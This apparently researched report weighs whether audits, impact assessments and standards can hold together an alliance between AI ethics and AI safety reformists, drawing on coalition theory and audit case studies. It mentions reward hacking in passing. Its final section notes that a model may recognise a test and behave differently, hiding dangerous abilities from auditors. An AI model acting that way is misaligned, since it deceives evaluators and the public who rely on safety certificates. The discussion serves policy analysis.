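# Auditing and standards as common ground between AI ethics and AI safety reformists

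## The two camps and the instruments in dispute

AI ethics and AI safety are two communities of researchers and advocates who study the harm that artificial intelligence can do and press companies and governments to prevent it. The AI ethics camp works mainly on harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination by automated systems, surveillance, poor conditions for the workers who label training data, and automated decisions that nobody can appeal. The AI safety camp works mainly on preventing catastrophes, meaning mass-casualty attacks aided by AI or the loss of human control over AI systems. The two have quarrelled for years, most publicly in 2023 over an open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful models. Yet people in both camps ask for much the same oversight: independent audits, impact assessments, risk-management standards and checks on products before sale.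 People disagree about whether support for these measures can hold an alliance together, and whether it can do so for longer than a shared wish to ban or halt AI systems could.

### What each camp fears and what it accepts as evidence

The ethics camp starts from systems already in use. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace its roots to critical theory, applied ethics and science and technology studies, a field that examines technologies together with the societies that build them. From this perspective, a biased hiring tool is a technical fault that also repeats an older inequality at scale. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, add that AI ethics gained momentum when deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harm. Its two main conferences, FAccT (fairness, accountability and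 transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society), both began in 2018.

For this camp, evidence means measurements of products on the market and accounts from the people those products affect. The well-known Gender Shades study, for example, compared the error rates of commercial face-analysis systems across combinations of gender and skin tone. Bogen (2025) reports in *Assessing AI* that the researchers credit the study with getting three major vendors to shrink the gaps it had found.

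The safety camp grew out of philosophy. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a machine far more capable than people could end human civilisation, and that preventing this had to come first. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this worry into an engineering agenda of five problems. One was reward hacking, where a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, shaped the field's priorities. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, safety research has no peer-reviewed conference entirely its own, and much of it circulates as preprints and blog posts from laboratories and individual researchers. Because the catastrophe lies in the future, the evidence is necessarily indirect: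 arguments about what more capable systems would do, benchmark scores, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour.

Each camp has a complaint about the other, and both complaints are partly about evidence. The ethics camp's complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, is that focusing on speculative disasters draws money, talent and attention away from harms that fall on marginalised people now. The safety camp's complaint, the scoping argument, is that a call for justice or inclusivity may be right and still give an engineer nothing definite to build or test. Bo and colleagues found a somewhat similar friction when they surveyed 93 researchers across the two fields. Those with technical backgrounds tended to put less value on studies with human participants. This difference matches the camps only loosely, because the survey grouped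 people by discipline and AI ethics includes plenty of technical work.

The two-way split is a simplification. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh adopt it to make the literature manageable, and they warn against the caricatures that come with it, such as the belief that every safety researcher prioritizes the far future or that ethics researchers deny what AI can do.

Many of the bodies active in AI policy belong to neither camp. Consumer associations, trade unions, civil-liberties groups and democracy organisations predate the quarrel and take up AI as one issue among several. One is the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Washington organisation that published Bogen's study. It defends civil rights in digital life generally, and its work on AI assessment ranges from biased hiring software to bills about mass casualties. This report treats such bodies as a separate group, so a letter signed by a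 safety organisation and a consumer group is not evidence that the two camps cooperate, though it may be good politics.

### Reformists and abolitionists

Each camp contains both reformists and abolitionists, which makes four groups. Reformists accept that people will build and use AI and want rules, checks and duties placed on it. Abolitionists want to ban or halt a class of AI system or a kind of AI development.

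Inioluwa Deborah Raji is a reformist in the ethics camp. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) surveyed how audits work in finance, environmental protection and health care, and drew lessons for auditing algorithms. They conclude that audits alone will probably not make anyone accountable, because a company can ignore an audit's findings or use a favourable audit to hide a deeper failure. They want better-designed audits, with independent selection and payment of auditors, real access to systems, clear standards and published reports.

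The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group in Los Angeles, is on the abolitionist side of the same camp. In *The Ghosts of White Supremacy in AI Reform*, it lumps audits, transparency rules and oversight boards together as "surveillance bureaucracy". It argues that supervision implies there is a correct way to do police surveillance, which makes the technology look respectable and makes it harder to remove. The better audit design that Raji and colleagues propose would not answer this objection, since a more credible audit would lend the police more credibility.

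The clearest example among the safety reformists is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit whose launch Fortune (2026) reported in January 2026. Its founder, Miles Brundage, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then led policy research at OpenAI, according to IFP's *Miles Brundage* profile. AVERI wants outside auditors to examine the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

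Yudkowsky represents the safety abolitionists. According to Roytburg and Miller, he argues that any superintelligence derived from current methods will be uncontrollable and will lead to human extinction. Someone who believes this would see little use in audits, because no known safeguard would merit certification. Yudkowsky has called for a worldwide halt.

The two abolitionist groups want to stop different things. One wants to end uses of AI such as predictive policing, which would not slow the training of frontier models. The other wants to halt that training, which would leave existing police software running.

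The line between reform and abolition is contested. The social philosopher André Gorz distinguished "reformist reforms", which seek improvements within an existing system, from "non-reformist reforms", which start from the society one wants and work back to a next step. *Data Science as Political Action* (2018) applies the distinction to software that scores defendants before trial, and argues that improving such tools can make structural change harder. *Reforming Abolition*, a law review article, doubts that Gorz's distinction is a useful way to classify people, since most abolitionists want to reform something and disagree mainly about what to reform.

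It is more practical to apply the labels to demands, so that one author can hold both. For example, *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of published algorithm audits, recommends abolishing some algorithms used in criminal justice, where the process they serve is already oppressive, and auditing other systems more.

### The four instruments

People in this field often use "audit", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, as Bogen complains. The instruments are easier to tell apart if we ask who does the work, when, against what criteria, and what happens if the result is bad.

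A third-party audit is an examination of an AI system, model or company against stated criteria by a body that neither built it nor uses it. It can take place before or after release, once or on a schedule. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for continuous audits whose findings lapse when the system changes. The criteria may be a law, a technical standard or the company's own published promises. In hiring, a common measure is the impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the most favoured group. If a tool selects 30 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, the ratio is 0.6, below the 0.8 threshold generally used in US employment testing. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) hold that an audit must end in a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, so that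 others can act on it.

The consequences of an unfavorable audit depend on the law. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers very large online platforms and search engines, the auditor must recommend improvements and a timetable whenever its opinion is not fully positive. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models that never became law, would have let the state's attorney general demand the audit report and sue over violations. Where no such law applies, the company may ignore the report.

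Sources disagree about whether an auditor paid by the audited company counts as "third-party." *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves the term for auditors who have no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) likewise excludes firms hired by the company, which it calls "external" auditors. Lam and colleagues allow the audited company to pay a third-party auditor if there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest. The definition above covers both hired firms and unpaid outsiders, so a claim that a third party audited a system is incomplete without information about who paid and who chose the auditor.

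An impact assessment is a documented study of who may be harmed by a system and how. The developer or the organisation using the system usually writes it before deployment. Its criteria are deliberately loose, because part of its purpose is to discover harms that nobody had listed. It produces a ranked account of risks, whereas an audit produces a verdict. Colorado's 2024 AI act required organisations using covered systems to describe the intended uses, the potential risks and their plans for measuring and reducing bias. A company cannot exactly fail an assessment, but it can skip it, do it badly or ignore the findings. The penalty then depends on whether a statute requires the assessment or requires action on the results. The federal Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Congress has not passed, would have required both, obliging companies to attempt to mitigate any "likely material negative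 impact".

A voluntary risk-management framework is a published guide to how an organisation can notice and handle risk. The main American example is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It groups the work under four headings: map the risks, measure them, manage them, and govern the whole process. The company's own staff do this, ideally from the first design onwards and for as long as the system runs. Each organisation adapts the framework's recommendations to its own case. Falling short of them has no legal consequence in itself, but an outside auditor can assess a company against the framework, and a law or a purchasing contract can make following it a condition.

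Conformity assessment, a procedure from EU product law, is how a provider shows that a product meets legal requirements before selling it. The EU AI Act's *Annex VI* applies it to "high-risk" AI systems, with requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, education, credit and law enforcement, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The 2024 text, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), gives no role in these cases to a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a government. The European Commission's *Article 43* page explains that providers of biometric systems may instead choose between self-assessment and a notified body, depending on how far they have applied harmonised standards, the European technical standards that carry a presumption of compliance.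 (An amending regulation changed parts of this article in July 2026.) A system that does not conform may not lawfully go on the EU market, which is a more serious consequence than failure has under the other instruments.

*Addressing the regulatory gap* classifies conformity assessment as a kind of audit. That fits when a notified body does the checking, but when the provider does it alone, it is a self-assessment with legal force and does not provide the independent scrutiny an advocate may have asked for.

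### What would make an alliance durable

An alliance is durable if its members keep acting together after a defeat, a change of government or an offer that satisfies only one camp. Four tests make this concrete enough to check.

The first is that the same organisations act together more than once. A single letter with many signatures commits each signatory to very little. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe "compartmentalised coexistence", in which groups share conferences and standards meetings and state their priorities side by side, but never work through their disagreements. Such groups can still look united to a regulator. Repeatedly drafting, testifying or running evaluations together is better evidence.

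The second test is whether the partnership survives a loss. Partners have an easy reason to stay while they expect to win a vote, so their behavior in the year after the bill fails or a hostile administration takes office is more informative.

Third, the partners refuse a settlement that serves only one of them. Suppose a legislature offers to mandate audits for bioweapon risk if audits for discrimination are dropped from the bill. To stay loyal to the ethics groups, the safety groups would have to give up audits they want. The ethics groups would face the same choice if the offer were reversed. This is probably the most telling of the four tests and the hardest to apply, since such refusals tend to happen in private and leave little record.

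The fourth test is whether the joint work produces anything lasting that does not depend on goodwill, such as a statute, a staffed office, or a budget line.

An alliance can pass the fourth test and still break up, so three kinds of survival need separate treatment. The institution survives if the law, agency or standard still exists. The alliance survives if the organisations that fought for the institution still act together. The protection survives if the people it was meant for are actually safer or have a remedy they can use. A standards office can keep publishing long after its supporters have stopped working together, and a coalition can last while the rule it won goes unenforced.

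The EU AI Act shows that a law can remain in place while the protection it offers is delayed. The Act entered into force in August 2024. In July 2026 an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cooley. The National Law Review reports that duties for stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The people these systems assess must therefore wait sixteen months longer for the Act's safeguards.

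Bans can also leave the practice they target unchanged. In 2020 a community campaign forced the Los Angeles police to stop using PredPol, a program that predicted where crime would occur. The department announced a new framework, "Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing", the same month. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition maintains that the department kept using the same data and policing in the same way. The coalition opposes all police surveillance, and the department described the change as a gain in accountability. But if the coalition is right, its campaign ended the use of the software and still gained very little for the residents of Skid Row, the heavily policed district where it is based.

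## The case for alliance through auditing and standards

The first argument for working together is that the two camps have common opponents. Arnold and Toner, both at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* (2024) that by attacking each other the camps were helping technology lobbyists who oppose any practical control on AI. They point to a venture capitalist's manifesto, popular in Silicon Valley, that lists existential risk, tech ethics and social responsibility under the heading "The Enemy". When they wrote, in August 2024, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills and let most of them stall. Arnold and Toner thought a joint campaign could do better, since unlikely allies can have outsize influence in Washington.

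### Measures that both camps can want

Arnold and Toner propose six measures that advocates in each camp could support for their own reasons. Two would help governments understand AI. Agencies need expert staff, which requires higher public salaries, adequate budgets and faster federal hiring. They also need better measurement science, because developers nearly always assess the risks of their own systems and rely on improvised red-teaming that produces no reproducible metrics. Without standard metrics, a marketing team can pick whichever results make the product look best.

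Third-party audits would put outsiders in charge of the testing. The US government could require outside auditors to certify at least some of the AI systems that federal agencies buy, which would give developers a reason to hire auditors. It could also set up a public body to supervise these private auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the firms that audit listed companies' accounts.

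The other three measures are a public system for tracking AI incidents, with government funding and investigatory powers; a duty to disclose information such as training data, internal test results and risk-management practices; and clear rules on who pays when an AI system causes damage.

Incident tracking is perhaps the clearest case of one measure with two justifications. Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly cuts off thousands of claimants. An ethics group can use the record of the incident to demand redress, while a safety researcher can study it for a fault that a more capable system might repeat, if future systems turn out to be scaled-up versions of current ones. There is less common ground on liability, where Arnold and Toner find agreement only "in broad strokes". They drew up the list from their own research and from conversations with advocates, so it is evidence that the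 camps' demands are compatible, but not that any organisations have campaigned for them together.

### Agreement without shared reasons

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this sort of bargain an incompletely theorised agreement. People agree on a result and a narrow explanation for it, and leave their deeper principles out of the discussion. Three people may all want a law protecting endangered species, one out of duty to nature, another because the species keep an ecosystem stable, and the third because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. They can pass the law without settling who is right. Sunstein also describes how the seven members of the United States Sentencing Commission could not agree on whether punishment should follow what offenders deserve or what deters crime, and based their guidelines mainly on the average of past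 sentences.

Sunstein's account includes a reason why such agreements might survive when one side loses a decision. When nobody has ruled on the underlying theories, the losers "lose a decision, but not the world", and may win on another occasion. An ethics group that loses a vote on the scope of an audit has not had to declare that discrimination matters less than extinction, so it can argue its case again next year.

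This is difficult to apply to audits because, as Sunstein recognises, people can also agree on a general principle and disagree about what it requires. Most people favour racial equality, for example, but many of them disagree about affirmative action. Legislators often create regulatory agencies this way, by telling them to be "reasonable" or to leave "a margin of safety", and other people then have to decide what the words mean. A joint call for "independent audits" may also be an agreement only on a general principle. The argument over what the auditors should test for would then start later, possibly in a standards committee where few of the signatories have a seat. According to Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), lawyers who disagree on an abstraction move to something more particular. For the two camps, this would mean negotiating the actual tests before announcing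 the alliance.

Sunstein was also writing mainly about judges, who have to decide the case in front of them and keep working with the same colleagues, whereas advocacy groups can leave an alliance. He adds that agreement on a rule does not guarantee that the rule is good.

Stix and Maas (2021) brought the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement into AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*, which discusses "near-term" and "long-term" concerns, roughly the division between the ethics and safety camps. They think such an agreement is suitable when the underlying disagreement looks intractable for now and some shared practical problem is urgent. They suggested agreements on norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules on military AI, protection of public debate against disinformation, and limits on systems that covertly steer what people see and do. Auditing is not on that list,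 but it comes up when they explain how concrete an agreement must be. A certification scheme with named safety tests would be concrete enough, unlike a statement that developers should ensure responsible AI.

Stix and Maas support their case with history. In 2003 a public dispute between the nanotechnology advocate Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley reduced their field to a caricature, and Stix and Maas think researchers missed a chance to press together for responsible development. By contrast, the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s maintained broad agreement on concrete policy goals, won over officials, and helped prepare the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. Their example is good evidence for having a concrete shared goal, but it fits poorly with preferring audits to prohibitions, because the scientists wanted to restrict a class of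 weapon.

Stix and Maas call their proposal a stopgap and acknowledge its weaknesses. Partners who have never examined their disagreement do not know where their agreement ends, so it may break down without warning when AI changes. Agreeing quickly on one policy might also end a discussion that would have led both camps to a better one. If the agreed text is too vague to commit anyone to anything, the partners have postponed their argument without gaining a policy.

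### Why a working institution might hold allies together

The camps might agree once in this way, but whether their alliance would last depends on what happens after a law or standard takes effect. Those who think it would last can point to several features of audits and standards.

Both camps need information that companies hold. Researchers who study discrimination want error rates for different groups and the origin of the training data, while those who study catastrophic risk want the results of tests for dangerous capabilities and the company's plan for halting a release. A company may object to releasing any of this, citing commercial secrecy. A legal power to compel disclosure despite that objection could serve both camps if drafters write it broadly enough.

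The procedures also recur, since auditors report every year or after each major change, standards bodies revise their texts, and agencies invite comments on draft rules. Organisations that want influence have to keep taking part, and they meet the same people each time, so a group that abandons its partners one year will need their support the next. A campaign with a single goal, such as a ban, gives its members fewer occasions to work together after the vote, although a ban also needs people to defend and enforce it.

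A law that requires audits creates jobs for supervisors, auditors and compliance staff, who then have a practical interest in the system's survival, whatever they think about AI. Political scientists may have underrated such motives. Policy & Politics' *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy* (2026) reports Pechmann and Hinkel's argument that research on policy coalitions has concentrated on beliefs about the public good and paid too little attention to financial gain and political influence.

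Finally, neither camp has to concede that the harms the other worries about matter more. An audit can have one part on discrimination and another on loss of control, and each camp can regard its own part as the important one. This works as long as there is enough money for both. An auditor with thirty days to examine a model has to decide how many to spend on each part, which reopens the question of which harms matter more.

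### What political science predicts

The advocacy coalition framework gives reason to doubt this argument. The political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed it in the 1980s to explain how groups form alliances and change policy over a decade or more. In *The advocacy coalition framework*, Weible and Nohrstedt (2012) describe a coalition as people and organisations that share beliefs about a policy field and coordinate their actions to a significant degree. The framework sorts beliefs into three tiers. Deep core beliefs are general values that a person applies to every subject. Policy core beliefs concern one field, and include how serious its problems are and what part the state should play. Secondary beliefs concern details such as policy instruments, budgets and monitoring.

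Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected the line-up of allies and opponents to stay fairly stable for about a decade when policy core beliefs are in dispute. They expected allies to agree on core beliefs and differ more on secondary matters. They expected people under pressure to give up secondary positions before admitting any weakness in their core beliefs.

A demand for audits is a secondary belief, since an audit is an instrument. If the two camps share only this demand, their alliance should be fragile. A safety group offered audits for catastrophic risk alone could accept without giving up anything in its policy core. Audits for discrimination would be what it could most easily give up. The framework also includes the "devil shift", people's tendency to exaggerate their opponents' power and malice. Two camps with a history of public quarrels are likely to be prone to it.

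The camps may, however, share more than an instrument. Kammerer and Ingold (2025), in *The Hierarchy of Beliefs and Coordination*, count both the seriousness of a problem and the proper extent of state intervention as policy core beliefs. By that standard, reformists in the two camps share part of their core, because they agree that governments should intervene even though they disagree about which problem is most serious. Their alliance should last longer if the preference for intervention matters more than the choice of problem. The same reasoning applies to people who want bans, so the framework does not by itself favour reformists. It mainly suggests that alliances within a camp should outlast alliances between camps.

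Weible and Nohrstedt acknowledge that the evidence for the framework's expectations about coalitions is mixed. Some studies found stable membership and others found defections. Kammerer and Ingold studied whether working together changes what people believe. They followed organisations in Swiss climate policy through three rounds of data between 2004 and 2022. They used surveys to identify who collaborated with whom, and submissions to government consultations to identify what each organisation believed. With a statistical model of how both changed, they found that organisations with similar beliefs became more likely to collaborate, and that collaborating organisations became more alike in their beliefs. They suggest that bargaining over secondary matters may, over time, bring core beliefs closer together.

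This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that ethics and safety groups could start with audits and grow closer. But the Swiss working relationships were unstable. Only about 10 per cent of the collaborative ties recorded in the first two surveys appeared in both. Between the second and third surveys the figure was 36 per cent, similar to that for shared beliefs. The comparison is rough because the set of organisations also changed. Switzerland also has a formal consultation procedure that brings opponents into lawmaking early, and American advocates may not be able to count on anything similar.

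In new policy fields, organisations seem less bound to work with those who share their core beliefs. Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, surveyed organisations involved in three fairly new Swiss issues: fracking in one canton, food waste, and resistance to antibiotics. Organisations with the same core beliefs often favoured different measures, and many coordinated with others outside their own belief group. On antibiotic resistance, a group of five organisations opposed to market-based regulation had 35 per cent of the possible working ties among them, while groups defined by core beliefs had 19 per cent at most. The food-waste case did not show the same advantage for agreement on measures.

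Ingold and colleagues consider a policy field new when the issue is new, few or no policies exist, and it is unclear which level of government is responsible. AI policy in the United States still roughly fits this description, with Congress and the states disputing who should regulate. An alliance over audits may therefore be easier to form now than the older theory implies. The Swiss surveys don't show whether such an alliance would last, because each recorded a single moment. The researchers also link their findings to earlier work on "coalitions of convenience", which other scholars call ephemeral.

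Loosely affiliated coalitions may need less ideological agreement than closely cooperating ones, according to a review of coalition research from the Public Welfare Foundation (2025). Ethics and safety groups could therefore sign a letter together quite easily, but their differences are more likely to cause trouble when they draft a bill or design an audit.

The best reply to the framework comes from research on policy feedback, which studies how a policy changes the politics that follow it. In *Explaining Advocacy Coalition Change with Policy Feedback*, Schmid, Sewerin and Schmidt (2019) traced the coalitions around German energy policy between 1983 and 2013. They coded 3,900 statements by 288 organisations and politicians in newspaper articles from three parliamentary terms, then used parliamentary debates to look for the causes of change. In the 1980s the coalition for renewable energy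 was small, and most participants backed coal, nuclear power or both. By the last term, the renewables coalition was the largest of the three coalitions.

Government policy had helped create these new supporters. Research subsidies and guaranteed payments for renewable electricity built a market, and firms and trade associations entered politics to defend it. Germany's renewable capacity grew from about 7 gigawatts in 2000 to about 85 in 2015. Some existing participants also changed their minds. Conservative politicians who had dismissed renewables as too small to matter later cited their growing share of electricity, falling costs and wider benefits. Schmid and colleagues therefore distinguish feedback through resources, which creates or removes interested parties, from feedback through interpretation, which changes how people judge a policy.

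An audit law could work the same way. Audit firms would lobby to keep it, and a few years of useful findings might persuade sceptical legislators. The alliance might then need less agreement on fundamentals than Sabatier expected, because new members with a stake in the law would help sustain it.

The German case also complicates the argument, because feedback there enlarged one coalition at its rivals' expense rather than holding two uneasy partners together. An auditing industry would likewise want more audits, but it could earn all its fees from tests for discrimination or all of them from tests for bioweapons risk, so it would have no commercial reason to insist on both. Prohibition also produced feedback. After successive governments decided to phase out nuclear power, Siemens, which had built all of Germany's nuclear plants, left the reactor business in 2011, and the pro-nuclear coalition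 lost an important member. A ban that removes its opponents can therefore last, as can a subsidy that creates supporters. Feedback can also undermine a policy, for instance if costly audits turn companies and the public against the law. And because feedback starts only once a policy exists, it cannot keep an alliance together through the years of defeat that may come first.

### Shared problems and shared venues

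Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish three things that people may mean by bridging the divide: linking the two communities, reconciling their worldviews, and working on problems that both already have. They argue only for the third. The communities may not need to come together. They have different priorities and funders, and a forced merger might destroy a useful variety of approaches.

Ethics and safety researchers both worry that tests of AI systems may not measure what their makers think they measure. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks never define the quality they are supposed to capture. Safety researchers worry about "probes", tools meant to detect from a model's internal activity whether it represents a sentence as true. Some probes may instead detect a superficial feature, such as the word "not". Either fault could make an audit worthless, and people can correct either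 without deciding whether bias or extinction matters more. Both groups also face the problem that safeguards can conflict. Some methods for reducing toxic output, for example, have made models more biased against marginalised groups, which an auditor who checked only for toxicity would miss.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which the camps can deal with each other. In *radical confrontation*, each side tries to discredit the other. This can expose hidden assumptions and show whose evidence counts as authoritative, but it easily turns into attacks on motives. In *disengagement*, researchers refuse to discuss the dispute, often on the grounds that technical work comes first. This spares them some friction and may protect their funding, but it leaves caricatures uncorrected. It is by far the most common of the four in the published research. In *compartmentalised coexistence*, the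 camps share venues without arguing. In *critical bridging*, they state their disagreement openly while cooperating selectively, for example through joint red-teaming or jointly designed evaluations and standards.

Their warning about coexistence bears on the case for audits because standards meetings are one place where coexistence occurs. A committee can assign fairness to one group and loss of control to another, then combine their chapters in one document. This united front has political value, but if no one has asked how the chapters interact, the committee may miss problems that belong to both, such as the conflict between safeguards. Either camp may also use the other's concerns as rhetorical cover without changing its own work. Members can attend for years without ever having to defend each other's demands. Regular meetings are therefore weaker evidence of an alliance than those who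 argue from recurring procedures assume.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that interest in joint work on oversight came mostly from the safety field. Among the papers they classed as critical bridging, 13 of the 38 from the safety field discussed public oversight, including audits and incident reporting, compared with 1 of the 21 from the ethics field. These numbers are small, and a language model assigned the themes without an independent check. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also credit ethics researchers with a substantial body of work on audit methods, so the low count does not mean that the field neglects auditing. But 7 of the 26 ethics papers that confronted the safety field discussed public oversight, so ethics researchers in this sample who wrote about both oversight and AI safety were usually arguing against the safety camp.

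## The case against: weak audits and the appeal of prohibition

Audits have critics in both camps, and those in the ethics camp include some of the people who know audits best. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, set out its objections in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023), when lawmakers in Europe and the United States were adopting audits, impact assessments and rules on access to company data as their main response to harmful AI. The institute saw some value in the extra scrutiny, but thought campaigners were putting disproportionate effort into it, often to the exclusion of other remedies.

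### Who controls the audit

AI Now complains that these instruments regulate procedure. They require a company to inspect, document or disclose something, while a "bright-line" rule bans a practice. Companies can treat procedural duties as a routine business expense, which makes such duties easier to pass into law and less likely to change much. At a congressional hearing in 2022, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce called prescriptive regulation premature and endorsed voluntary frameworks like NIST's. Microsoft, Google, Meta, IBM and others had launched their own auditing tools. These efforts depended on management's goodwill. Twitter dissolved its ethics team after Elon Musk took over, and Microsoft laid off its AI ethics and society team in March 2023.

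The industry's interest in auditing has grown since then. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. That month, Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, called for a structure that "doesn't rely on this industry's permission to do its job".

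Another complaint is that nobody has settled what auditors should look for. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to audit for "systemic risks to fundamental rights", a phrase so broad that an auditor can concentrate on whatever threatens the company least. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, said she would never take on "auditing Facebook" because its harms were too diffuse for any template. AI Now prefers investigations in which officials check whether a company has broken a clearly stated rule, such as the British privacy regulator's investigation of the face-recognition company Clearview AI.

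The work of finding harm also tends to fall on people with few resources. Proposals to involve affected communities in audits would add to the unpaid work of people the systems have already hurt. Rules on data access depend on there being plenty of well-funded researchers to use the data, and companies can still obstruct those researchers. In 2021 Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators, and that company policies often discouraged their work.

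AI Now's most basic worry is about the questions that audits leave out. It cites Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who ask a question that an audit of error rates cannot answer: "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?"

These objections are strongest against audits that companies run or pay for. AI Now itself describes audits by journalists and independent researchers, including Gender Shades, as "pivotal in galvanizing advocacy". Its claim that audits displace stronger measures is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can know which laws campaigners would have won by asking for something else.

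### Audit-washing

A weak audit may be worse than none if it persuades people that someone has dealt with the problem. Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu call this "audit-washing" in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (German Marshall Fund, 2022), by analogy with greenwashing. The company takes credit for scrutiny without doing the work real scrutiny requires.

One of their examples is a privacy review of Google. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme. The assessor measures the company against the company's own goals, which is less rigorous than an audit against an external standard. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although during the same period it had lost several court rulings, some of which suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law.

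Facebook's civil rights audit had a different weakness, in that nobody could make the company act on the findings. Facebook commissioned the audit in 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, and the auditors published their final report, 89 pages long and highly critical, in July 2020. They were evidently independent enough to embarrass their client, writing that its decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump was a significant setback for civil rights. Rashad Robinson, president of the civil rights group Color of Change, said that without action the audit was "a road map without a vehicle". Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company would not make every change the auditors called for.

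Google's assessment needed better criteria and Facebook's audit needed enforcement, and a legislature could supply both. Goodman and Tréhu therefore still favour audits, provided the law specifies who conducts them, what they cover, why and how. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) takes a similar position, warning that a badly designed assessment system could protect companies more than people. It cites New York City's law on hiring audits as one that seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Audit-washing is therefore an argument against weak audits, and it counts against audits altogether only if companies' influence means that campaigners can get only weak ones, which is roughly what AI Now fears.

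### How often audits lead to consequences

The broadest review of the record is *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability*, by Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024). Raji, the reformist whose proposals for better audits appeared earlier, is a co-author. The team collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 by going through the proceedings of conferences such as FAccT and AIES and searching two large research libraries. They also examined audits from journalism, civil society, government, law firms and consultancies, as well as reports that companies had commissioned on themselves.

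They conclude that it is "fairly uncommon" for an AI audit to lead to a product recall, a redesign, a new company policy or a ban, but they do not give an overall rate. They counted even media coverage of a neglected harm as an impact. Many academic authors did not seem to be seeking consequences. Among studies of particular products, models and algorithms, 32.5 per cent of abstracts mentioned some form of the word "bias", but only 14 per cent mentioned "accountability".

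Audits by people outside universities had achieved more, and those by journalists had achieved the most. Journalists' investigations helped end the use of a liver transplant allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients. They also helped bring about a settlement in which the US Department of Justice made Facebook stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil society group, won an injunction against welfare cuts that an algorithm had set for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho. The British privacy regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

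*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) draws a more favourable conclusion from the same review, namely that audits outside academia "often result in significant sanctions and changes". The evidence does not really support "often", because Birhane and colleagues chose well-known organisations as examples of each field. Their cases show that an audit can lead to a ban or a fine, but not how often this happens.

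Consultancies achieved the least. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit from O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, and set the scope itself. HireVue did not announce that it would drop facial analysis until a privacy group had filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission. Critics also accused HireVue of misrepresenting the auditors' findings.

Birhane and colleagues think an audit has more effect when it names a specific target and makes specific demands. Whether the auditor works inside or outside the company seems to matter less than the audit's goal, scope and publicity. But a narrow audit may miss the wider problem, and Birhane and colleagues mention harms that do not suit auditing at all, such as the chilling effect of surveillance and the concentration of corporate power. Campaigners against these harms need arguments about morality and rights.

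### Whether anyone can certify a frontier model

Critics in the safety camp doubt that auditors could certify a highly capable model even if companies gave them everything they asked for. Testers can confirm that a model has a dangerous ability by seeing the model use it. If they don't see it, the ability may be absent, they may not have found the right prompt, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. Customers and legislators may then rely on a safety certificate that doesn't account for the last two possibilities.

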